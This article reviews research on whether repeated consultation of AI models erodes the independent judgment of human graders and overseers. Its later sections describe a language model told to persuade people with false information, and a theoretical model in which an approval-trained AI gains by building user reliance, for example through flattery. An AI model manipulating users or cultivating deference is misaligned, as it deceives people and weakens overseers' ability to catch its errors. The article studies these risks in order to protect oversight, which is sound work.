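# Does repeated advice-taking from AI models erode the independent judgment that human overseers need?

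## What is independent judgment, and how is advice-taking measured?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce and do. Graders score a model's answers, auditors examine a system from outside the company that built it, and reviewers read an AI agent's code before it runs. Developers use these verdicts to train and evaluate models and to monitor them in use. An overseer is anyone whose judgment is supposed to catch a model's errors or misconduct. Overseers increasingly consult AI models while they work, partly for speed and partly because much of the material has become too hard for one person to judge alone. If hundreds of these consultations lead an overseer to see cases the way the model does, the overseer's judgment no longer provides much of an independent check on the model.

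The simplest case is a grader who asks a model for its view of an answer before scoring it. In a similar Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters judged whether individual sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. Working alone, the raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time on the same 1,918 sentences. The researchers then showed raters the fact-checker's output in various forms. Raters trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and quoted evidence, but relied on it too much when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence.

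Research of this sort belongs to scalable oversight, which uses AI help to let people supervise models on work they could not judge well alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. A red team, by contrast, looks for a system's failures by thinking and acting as an adversary would. If its members lost their independence, there would be attacks that none of them thought to try.

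### Three senses of independence

A judgment can be independent in the sense that the overseer made it before seeing the model's. This is easy to arrange, because the software only has to hide the model's judgment until the overseer has entered their own.

A grader has independence of ability if they could still reach a sound verdict without the model. Graders can lose this ability even if they always enter a score before seeing the model's, and they can keep it for years while rarely using it.

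Another kind is independence of error, which means that the overseer's mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases as the model's. Checking a model depends most directly on this kind, because a grader who is wrong on the same cases as the model catches none of its errors, no matter how early the grader recorded a score or how skilled the grader is on other cases.

A rater's accuracy can rise even as their errors stop being independent of the AI's. Suppose one of the DeepMind raters starts copying the AI's label every time. The rater's accuracy rises from about 75% to 87.7%, which is a gain if the only goal is good labels. But the AI mislabels about 123 of every thousand sentences, and the rater now repeats all of those errors, including some they would have caught by checking for themselves. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, the majority vote of unaided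 raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of AI advice affects its use, shows a milder version of the same trade-off. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants using one interface followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another interface, they followed more of the correct advice (77.4%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%). Because correct advice was three times as common, the second interface raised the share of trials on which people responded correctly to the advice from about 62% to about 67%. A manager judging by accuracy would choose it, even though overseers using it would catch about a fifth fewer of the AI's mistakes.

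### The judge-advisor experiment

Most laboratory evidence on advice comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the "judge") first writes down an estimate of the answer to a question. Typical questions are the distance between two cities or the number of coins in a jar. The experimenter then shows the judge an estimate from someone else, which may be another participant, a group or an algorithm, and the judge gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. Some experiments pay judges for accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets of this kind, with 17,296 participants.

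The standard result of such an experiment is a single ratio, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a grader first gives an answer 40 points out of 100, the model suggests 60, and the grader settles on 50. The grader has moved 10 of the 20 points between the first score and the model's, so the weight is 0.5. A grader who stays at 40 has a weight of 0, and one who moves to 60 has a weight of 1.

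Giving advice a high weight can be the right choice. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) showed that when a judge's and an adviser's estimates scatter independently around the true value, the best weight on the advice is the judge's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of the two error variances. That weight is 50% when the two are equally accurate and 75% when the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's. So a grader who relies heavily on a more accurate model may be right to do so, at least for the score on that one answer. But the formula assumes independent errors, and that assumption may not hold when a person has consulted the same model for months.

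The ratio also has defects. If the model's suggestion is the same as the grader's first score, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so researchers have to drop the case. If the two scores are close, small changes produce extreme weights. With a first score of 40 and a suggestion of 41, a grader who takes a second look at the answer and ends at 43 has a weight of 3, and one who ends at 38 has a weight of −2. Researchers often discard near-agreements or truncate every weight to the range from 0 to 1 to deal with this.

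The method of averaging can matter more than truncation or the choice of minimum gap. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast outcomes for a fictional city with the help of advice, some of it presented as coming from an organisation's own AI system. When the researchers computed the ratio for each round and averaged it within and then across participants, the weight on that AI's advice was 0.38 or 0.39, with or without truncation and whatever the minimum gap. When they fitted one common weight to all the rounds, it was 0.65. Unlike the average of ratios, the fitted weight gives far more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Both are legitimate summaries of the same behaviour, so weights from different studies should not be compared without checking how each was calculated. Rebholz (2023) proposes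 replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates the weight while allowing for differences between people and between questions.

An average weight may also not describe any individual. Ten graders who each go halfway to the model's score have a mean weight of 0.5, and so do ten graders of whom five ignore the model and five copy it, but in the second group five people are still deciding for themselves. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reanalysed three advice-taking studies and found three peaks in each: people who did not move, people who adopted the advice, and people somewhere in between. The people who did not move accounted for much of why the averages were low. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response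 and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied a great deal between studies, and in some of them more people declined the advice than compromised with it.

Advice can affect people even when its measured weight is zero. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people often kept their initial estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident in it. Similarly, a grader who never changes a score after seeing a model's advice may still become more confident because of it.

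### Yes-or-no decisions and overreliance

Many oversight decisions are binary, such as whether to approve code or whether a sentence is accurate. For these decisions, researchers measure advice-taking by how often people switch to the advice when it contradicts their first answer.

Simple agreement is a poor substitute. As Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out, a person who ends up agreeing with an AI may have held the same view from the start, so agreement alone cannot show influence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured both. Their participants made 50 predictions each, about strangers' incomes, about whether defendants would reoffend, or about whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. They answered, saw advice from AI models that were right 70% of the time, and answered again. These are the average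 rates for people who had a single AI adviser:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed and was right | 59% | 36% | 42% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 73% | 56% |

Agreement hardly differs between the tasks, while switching ranges from a third of disagreements to more than half.

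The lower rows of the table show whether people switched answers when they should have. Overreliance means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. On the income task, people with a correct first answer abandoned it about half the time when the AI contradicted them. On the reoffending task they did so only about a quarter of the time, but when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they rejected the AI's answer nearly two thirds of the time. Participants knew that a wrong prediction about a defendant could matter a great deal, which the researchers think made them more self-reliant, but it did not make them much better at telling good advice from bad.

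Published rates of overreliance can differ enormously because they use different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AI advisers, bad advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. That denominator includes every correct first answer, even those the AIs never challenged. The 51% implied by the income column is a share of only the cases where the AI was wrong and the person was right, so the two figures aren't comparable.

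Definitions of over-reliance also differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only when a person has the right answer and changes it after receiving wrong advice. This isolates the harm done by the advice, but it leaves out people who made the same error as the model from the start. That omission is serious for an overseer, because the error gets through either way and the model's agreement can make it harder to correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one of the two advisers confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

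### What a single consultation cannot reveal

Both the weight on advice and the switching rate use the person's first answer as the baseline. That is reasonable for one consultation, but over a year of consultations the baseline itself may move. The grader in the earlier example began at 40, heard 60 and settled on 50. Suppose that a year later the same grader, faced with a similar answer, begins at 55, hears 60 and settles on 57.5. The weight is 0.5 both times, so anyone tracking only the weight would report no change, although the gap between the grader's first answer and the model's has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If the grader eventually begins at 60, the weight is undefined and the case drops out of the data, so the measure cannot capture complete convergence.

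Advice on earlier questions can change people's first answers to later ones. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate air distances between European capitals, ten without advice and then twenty more. In the second phase, some students saw an earlier participant's estimate after giving their own, and a control group saw none. The control group's first estimates in that phase were off by 70% on average. First estimates by students who had been getting advice were off by 46% to 49%, even though they gave each one before seeing advice on that distance. Across three experiments, at least three quarters of the total benefit of good advice was already present in the first estimates. The rest came from how people weighted the advice, which is what most of this literature measures.

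The advisers in that study were people, and the change was an improvement; poor advice did no significant harm. The researchers think the students partly adopted their adviser's calibration, a general sense of whether their own guesses run too high or too low. But if graders learn from a model in the same way, they would presumably pick up its slant along with its accuracy, and their scores could improve while their errors came to resemble the model's.

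To find out whether repeated advice-taking erodes judgment, researchers also need to track overseers' unaided judgment over time. Overseers would have to judge some cases with known answers without the model, both before they start using it and at intervals afterward. A comparison group doing the same work without a model would show how much of any change comes from ordinary practice. Researchers would also need to compare the overseers' mistakes with the model's, because accuracy alone cannot show whether the two are becoming more alike.

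Few experiments resemble this, and the usual ones differ from real oversight in two other ways. Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and 20 used a step-by-step procedure, typically one in which participants answer, see advice, and then give a final answer. A working grader may well look at the model's verdict before answering. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues review suggests that making people commit to an answer before they see advice can reduce overreliance, so the standard experiment may understate how much such a grader would follow the model.

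## How much weight do people give a model's advice in a single consultation?

Psychologists studied how people take advice from one another long before language models existed, and their classic finding is that people give advice too little weight. People move toward the adviser's estimate but usually stay closer to their own, which researchers call egocentric discounting. Across the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, the average weight on advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), below the ideal of 0.5 for an independent adviser who is as accurate as the person receiving the advice.

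Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, review several compatible explanations for why people discount advice: they anchor on the number they have already written down, they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, and many are overconfident. A language model that explains its verdict supplies some of the missing reasons, so people may discount its advice less than the bare numbers used in most of these experiments.

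Of the factors Bailey and colleagues tested together, only what people had heard about the adviser clearly predicted how much weight they gave the advice. The weight averaged 0.48 when the description suggested a good adviser (such as an expert or the average of many earlier participants), 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.32 when it suggested a poor one. Even when people had reason to think the adviser was bad, they moved about a third of the way toward the advice. The age, gender and culture of the person receiving the advice made no detectable difference.

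When people knew little about the adviser, they moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as a stock forecast or a rating of a service, and 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer. Much grading of AI output is subjective or uncertain, since graders often have to judge how helpful or harmful a response is. The weight they give to advice may therefore be closer to 55%.

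The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39. The researchers found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and studies often truncate negative weights to zero, which raises the average. The literature search dates from February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the average includes no advice from the chatbots that overseers use now.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

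Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people discount algorithms more than they discount other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA applicants would do, based on their application data. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Others saw a human's forecasts (in some of the studies, their own), or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

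*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite, that participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than other people. In its judge-advisor experiments, everyone received the same advice and only the label changed. When participants guessed how heavy a person was from a photograph, they put a weight of 0.45 on advice they believed came from an algorithm and 0.30 on advice they believed came from other people. They showed the same preference when forecasting songs' chart positions and predicting whether one person would find another attractive, but it weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

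Several differences between the experiments together explain most of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's errors before asking them to rely on it, while Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who had seen no errors. The experiments also differed in what the algorithm was compared with. Participants in the photograph experiment were in effect ranking an algorithm against strangers, and they gave even the favoured algorithm less than half the weight. People can give more weight to an algorithm than to other advisers and still favour their own judgment over it.

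How much people appear to rely on a model also depends on the response that the experimenters ask for, because someone choosing whom to bet on has to pick one forecaster, whereas someone giving an estimate can blend the model's with their own. Suppose a forecaster believes that the model's error variance is 20% larger than their own. If they have to bet on one of the two, they should always bet on themselves. If they can combine the forecasts, and the errors are independent, the formula from Bednarik and Schultze gives the model a weight of 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 0.45.

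Task type accounts for some of the remaining differences. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) cites earlier work in which people preferred human advice on medical matters and on how funny a joke would be. For analytical questions with a correct answer, the evidence leans toward people giving more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's.

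### Harder questions

Bogert and colleagues directly tested the effect of task difficulty in three experiments with about 1,500 people in all. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, saw advice, and estimated again. A label attributed the advice to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...". This is a demanding comparison for the algorithm, because the average of thousands of guesses is often accurate and people tend to respect it.

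In the first experiment, the advice was always the true count, and each participant saw only one of the labels. The algorithm label raised the weight on advice by about 0.11, and by roughly another 0.04 on hard photographs. Difficulty had a larger effect, raising the weight on advice by about 0.15 whichever label it carried. In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, and the algorithm label made a detectable difference only on hard photographs.

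In the third experiment, half of the advice was now double the true count. Participants still showed appreciation, relying on the algorithm more than on the crowd overall. But they also showed a form of aversion, because bad advice lowered the weight they gave the algorithm by more than 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the crowd. People noticed these errors because a doubled count often looks wrong to anyone who has just studied the photograph.

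Studies disagree about the effect of difficulty. Logg and colleagues found that it made no difference to algorithm appreciation, and another study that Bogert and colleagues cite found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. If the crowd-counting result carries over to oversight, it applies where the stakes are highest, because overseers turn to a model for help mainly on material they find hard to judge. They would give its advice more weight on that material and be less able to notice the errors that might make them cautious.

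### Experts

The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues recruited held on to their own views more firmly than the novices in most experiments. According to Pálfi and colleagues, the professionals gave algorithmic advice a weight of only 0.15 to 0.30, even on questions outside their field, such as business forecasts.

British general practitioners behaved very differently when Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 of them to assess 20 hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of colorectal cancer. For each patient, the doctor estimated how many out of 100 similar patients would have the disease, then saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and answered again. Doctors who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

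The doctors' first estimates were 16.5 percentage points away from the calculator's on average, and their final estimates were 6.4 points away. The mean weight on advice was 0.54, among the highest in the literature, but only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29.0% of responses the doctor ignored the calculator entirely, and in 27.2% the doctor adopted its figure outright, so the final estimate added no second opinion. These are shares of responses, not doctors, so the same doctor may have ignored the calculator for one patient and copied it for the next.

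Half of the doctors had read how researchers built the calculator and that it correctly separated cancer patients from others about 90% of the time. This information made no detectable difference to how far doctors moved their estimates, once the analysis adjusted for the gap between their first estimate and the calculator's. That is surprising, because descriptions of the adviser matter a lot in the pooled data. Perhaps the doctors assumed that an algorithm in a study about cancer risk would be good.

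Two features of the study probably increased the weight the doctors gave the calculator's advice. First, the case descriptions contained only the kinds of facts that QCancer uses, so the doctors had no relevant information that the calculator lacked. A doctor seeing a real patient would have more information and better reason to overrule it. Second, the doctors were volunteers from a pool of 400 who had taken part in the group's earlier research. The lack of private information makes the study a closer match for AI grading, because a grader and the model they consult often read exactly the same text.

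The contrast between the doctors and the security professionals suggests that expertise alone does not determine how much weight a person gives to advice. The doctors used a specialised tool on the problem it was designed for, whereas the security professionals faced a mixture of tasks. No one has yet established which of these differences matters most. Neither group was checking the work of the system that advised it.

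### AI advisers in 2026

The city-forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri compares AI and human advice more directly. Its participants, who took part as a university course assignment, received advice under three descriptions: an "enterprise AI" that the city itself used, a "personal AI" like the assistants people use on their own, and a human expert. The researchers had written all the numbers in advance, so no participant was consulting a live model. The fitted weights and the averages of ratios for all three advisers were:

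| Adviser | One weight fitted to all rounds (95% interval) | Average of individual ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The data give no good reason to think that people weighted the three advisers differently. The fitted weights seem to rank enterprise AI first, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and the average of ratios reverses the order. Each weight also comes from only two rounds per person, with different forecasting tasks for each adviser and the same sequence for everyone. The data do suggest that all three advisers had considerable influence, especially when their advice was far from the participant's own forecast.

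In two further rounds, participants saw forecasts from both AIs at once. The fitted weights were 0.37 on enterprise AI, 0.28 on personal AI and 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast. Together, the two AIs received nearly two thirds of the weight, about the same share as enterprise AI had received when it was the only adviser.

These weights apply only when people see the advice. In ten other rounds, participants had to type in a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. Even when the code had just four characters, they obtained the forecast in only about half of the rounds, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. Grading software that automatically displays a model's verdict removes this small obstacle, which could increase the model's total influence even if graders give the verdicts they see the same weight as before.

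*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a larger effect. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever amount they invested. The better fund was not immediately obvious, and participants earned more if they chose well (University of Bayreuth, 2026). An AI chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers paid to persuade also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

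The experiment's results are percentage-point changes, not weights on advice, and a chatbot that can argue for its recommendation differs from a number on a screen. Still, the experiment is closer than the city forecasts to an overseer asking a current model for its opinion. It also shows how much harm a persuasive model can do when it recommends the wrong option, even though participants could have found the right one by working through the costs.

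### Stated distrust and actual influence

People's opinions of AI advice are a poor guide to how much it influences them. The most direct evidence comes from two studies at City, University of London, reported in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024). In these studies, 716 participants made investments for real rewards with advice from either an AI or a human. They used the two kinds of advice to a similar degree, even if they had said they preferred a human adviser. The psychological factors that predicted which adviser people preferred differed from those that predicted how they used the advice.

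Participants with a strong preference for one source made better use of information from that source. The experiments also involved more than a single consultation, with 32 rounds in the smaller study and 26 in the larger, according to a poster by Musso and Kappes (2023). The similarity between AI and human advice therefore appeared over a short series of decisions, during which participants could have adjusted to their adviser.

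In earlier interviews that Pálfi and colleagues describe in the cancer study, experienced general practitioners said that they ignored a risk algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgment. Yet in the study's experiment, doctors changed their estimates more when the calculator's estimate was further from their own, although the increase tapered off at large distances. The interviews and the experiment involved different doctors, but the contrast still shows that what doctors say about ignoring an algorithm is weak evidence of what doctors will do.

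Even a concrete reason for distrust may not reduce a chatbot's influence much. In one version of the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. The chatbot was just as influential as before.

Some research does find that reluctance toward AI affects decisions. In *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, Verdickt (2024) reports that 3,600 participants were less likely to follow investment advice when AI was involved. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants were predicting their own behaviour with no money at stake. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* is harder to dismiss. It found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, such as when adopting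 a health plan, where empathy and personal trust matter. They rated AI advice as equally good when they were only bystanders. An overseer scoring a model's answer also makes a decision, but it has few consequences for the overseer, and the meta-analysis found people more open to AI advice when the stakes were low or distant.

Favourable attitudes to AI may also predict how much weight people give its advice better than unfavourable attitudes do. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from humans. Those with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by the AI's guidance. A lab could reasonably worry about graders who are enthusiastic about the model they consult. Sceptical graders could be swayed too, because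 a person can sincerely say they prefer human advice and still move halfway to the model's answer.

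## Does reliance grow with repeated consultation?

In short experiments, people rely heavily on an AI adviser from the start and cut back mainly when they learn that it was wrong. These experiments have not found that reliance grows steadily with repeated consultation, but it could still build over longer periods. People already give AI advice considerable weight in a single consultation, so even a small increase each time could eventually leave an overseer with little independent influence on the verdict. A theoretical model suggests that an AI rewarded for its users' approval could gain by encouraging greater reliance.

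### Five conversations with one assistant

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the early experiments they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered each again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Participants did not know about this instruction, though they had read that the adviser might not always be correct.

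The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record: it argued for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant won people over in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four:

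| Fifth question | Feedback | Right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant was confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

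After four confirmed successes, the assistant argued for a wrong answer and persuaded 67% of participants to abandon the right one, which they had been 95% sure of on average. Their trust was misplaced, and an overseer would face a similar situation if a usually reliable model made a rare but serious error. Feedback protected people from the bad assistant, but it may have made them more vulnerable to the good one, which persuaded only 38% of those who had never received confirmation that it was right. Each percentage comes from a group of about 50 people.

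Reliance began high, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to defer once the assistant had proved itself. In the experiment that used questions people were unsure about and gave no feedback, reliance showed no systematic change over the five conversations. In the matching experiment with feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, but only 35% in the fourth. The researchers conclude that people lose trust in these assistants with experience more than they gain it.

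Some evidence suggests that success builds trust too. In the same experiment, the share of people the always-correct assistant persuaded when it disagreed with them rose from 80% to 95%. In a later experiment with feedback, a model with a perfect record persuaded 83% in the first conversation and 90% in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was also uneven, because the model mostly defended true answers in the first conversation but defended false ones half the time in the last. When the last conversation was compared with first conversations that had a more similar mix, the increase was from 74% to 90%. This analysis was exploratory, and the result was not significant with a different baseline.

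### Hints and human advisers

To test whether conversation builds trust in a way that a bare recommendation does not, the researchers gave some participants only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. In the fifth round, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17%. But the assistant's record had a similar effect in both formats. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of people if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Participants may therefore have learned only whether the source was worth following, without forming a personal bond with it.

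The language model was also more persuasive than human advisers. Across all five conversations in the final experiment, participants ended up with the model's assigned answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The gap was present in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. A perfect record helped the model much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

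The human advisers, however, were other participants, not experts. The researchers had told them to defend a randomly chosen answer, and the advisers often made false claims even when defending correct answers. An overseer's experienced colleague might be far more persuasive.

### Learning whom to trust without feedback

Participants without feedback did notice some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of the experiment comparing conversations with hints, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it did not. Yet people who had heard four false arguments were about as easy to persuade in the fifth conversation as people who had heard four true ones. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer to a particular question, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

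A low opinion of the assistant did not always stop people from being persuaded by it either. In the experiment with feedback on questions people were unsure about, participants rated the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation. An overseer looking for deliberate misconduct needs to distinguish it from honest error, but these participants thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

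Older research on human advisers is more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the dates of historical events and showed them an adviser's guess with a range around it. People could learn something about the adviser's quality even without feedback. Jones and colleagues explain that a very wide range suggests the adviser is unsure, and a wildly wrong date reveals ignorance. A good guess can also remind people of something they half know. A choice between two answers provides fewer such clues, and a fluent model may be able to make an implausible answer sound plausible.

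Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a reasonable way to judge an adviser if the answers they agree on are usually right. Jones and colleagues made agreement uninformative by choosing questions so that participants got half of the first four wrong, and by having the assistant agree with them on half. People might therefore learn more about an adviser in ordinary use than they did in this experiment. But an overseer who judged a model by agreement would give it credit for sharing their mistakes.

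Even when people do see an error, the effect may not last. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds three rounds of hypothetical investment advice. Everyone received accurate advice in the first round. In the second, some received a bad recommendation and saw the fund lose money, and their trust fell sharply. An explanation of what had gone wrong helped restore it, and there were signs that trust ended up higher than it had started. The study measured trust through ratings, which don't show what people would do with their own money, but it suggests that a good explanation can offset the effect of seeing an error, whether or not the system has become more accurate.

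### Why a model might gain by building reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an AI that can only give advice. The central quantity in this mathematical model is reliance, written e, which is the fraction of the time that a person does what the advice directs instead of what they would have done anyway. It is not the same as the weight on advice, because the person in this model either complies or ignores the advice and never compromises. Reliance changes after each round:

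e(t+1) = (1 − d)e(t) + h(1 − e(t))

Here d is the share of existing reliance that fades in each round, and h is how strongly the latest message builds new reliance. The factor 1 − e(t) slows growth as reliance approaches its maximum. Suppose a person follows the advice 20% of the time, with d = 0.05 and h = 0.10. Existing reliance fades to 19% and the message adds 8 percentage points, bringing the total to 27%. If every message had the same effect, reliance would level off at h/(h + d), or about 67%.

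Developers often train models to produce answers that people approve of. Oberman assumes that approval depends partly on how useful an answer is and partly on reliance, because a user who already defers to the model questions its answers less and rates them higher. In each round, the model can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that increases reliance. The less helpful answer lowers approval somewhat in that round but raises it in every later round.

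In Oberman's numerical example, going from no reliance to full reliance adds 1 point of approval per round, and each reliance-building message subtracts 0.1 points. Each such message has h = 0.01, and reliance does not fade during a session. The discount factor is 0.95, so approval one round later counts 95% as much as approval now.

A reliance-building message at the start of a session raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, and so adds 0.01 points of approval in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds there are 14 later rounds, and the discounted gain is

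0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This gain is less than the 0.1 the AI loses by sending the message, so it does better not to send it. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, which is more than the loss. An AI that planned perfectly to maximise approval would therefore build reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

The behaviour changes abruptly at that point, but the initial effect is tiny. In a 16-round session, the AI gains overall from only the first reliance-building message, so reliance reaches just 1%. The effect is much larger in a relationship with no fixed end. With the same numbers, the AI would gain by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would continue until the person followed its advice about 90% of the time.

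The incentive to build reliance disappears if the AI gives little weight to the future. In this example, building reliance is never worthwhile when the discount factor is below about 0.91, however long the relationship lasts. Training that scores each reply entirely on its own would therefore give the AI no reason to do it. But the 0.91 threshold rests on the assumption that reliance-building messages get less immediate approval than plain ones. If users like a flattering answer as much as a plain one, any concern for later approval is enough to make flattery worthwhile. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although they could not establish that it was the cause.

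### What a cap and a reset would limit

A developer might test a model before release and find that users rarely follow its advice. Oberman proves that such a test cannot guarantee that harm will be low after release, because talking with the model can change how much people rely on it.

A cap on reliance, which holds whatever happens in the conversations, limits how much a person could lose if the advice became as harmful as possible from then on. In Oberman's simplest example, the AI recommends a worthless task to a person who would otherwise always choose a valuable one. Capping reliance at 20% limits the loss in each round to a fifth of the valuable task's value. The guarantee is much weaker in more complicated situations. With a discount factor of 0.95, it rules out no possible loss unless the cap is below 5%. A cap also leaves the AI with an incentive to build reliance up to the limit.

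A reset returns reliance to a starting level at the end of each session. If sessions are short enough, as in the example's 15-round sessions, the AI no longer has time to gain back what it gives up to build reliance. But a reset does not limit how much reliance can grow within a session. An AI that built reliance at every opportunity for some other reason could still raise it from 0 to 13% in 15 rounds.

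Caps and resets limit a model's future influence, but they do not correct mistakes an overseer has already made on its advice, such as approving faulty code or mislabeling training data. They also do nothing about skills that people lose through disuse.

### Does the theory fit the experiments?

Oberman's model assumes that reliance can grow with use, so it is not evidence that reliance does grow. Its equation, which Oberman calls a caricature, also ignores whether the advice is correct, and reliance can fall only by fading at a fixed rate. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, wrong advice lowered reliance when participants found out that it was wrong and had little effect otherwise. A more realistic equation would let growth and decline depend on what people learn about the adviser. An AI would probably have less incentive to build reliance if its users regularly discovered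 its errors, but the incentive could remain largely intact if they did not.

The numerical example also begins with no reliance, whereas many participants accepted the assistant's answer in their first conversation. That high starting level leaves less room for growth, but it also makes a reset less useful, because reliance would return to a high level. In practice, an overseer who has come to trust a model will presumably still trust it in a new session, even if the chatbot's memory has been cleared.

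The flat results without feedback do not rule out slow growth. Suppose a person begins by following the advice 83% of the time, and each message builds reliance at the rate in Oberman's example, with none of it fading. After four more rounds the figure would still be below 84%, a change too small for an experiment of this size to detect. After 200 rounds it would be about 98%. Jones and colleagues caution that hundreds of interactions over months or years could have very different effects from five conversations in one session.

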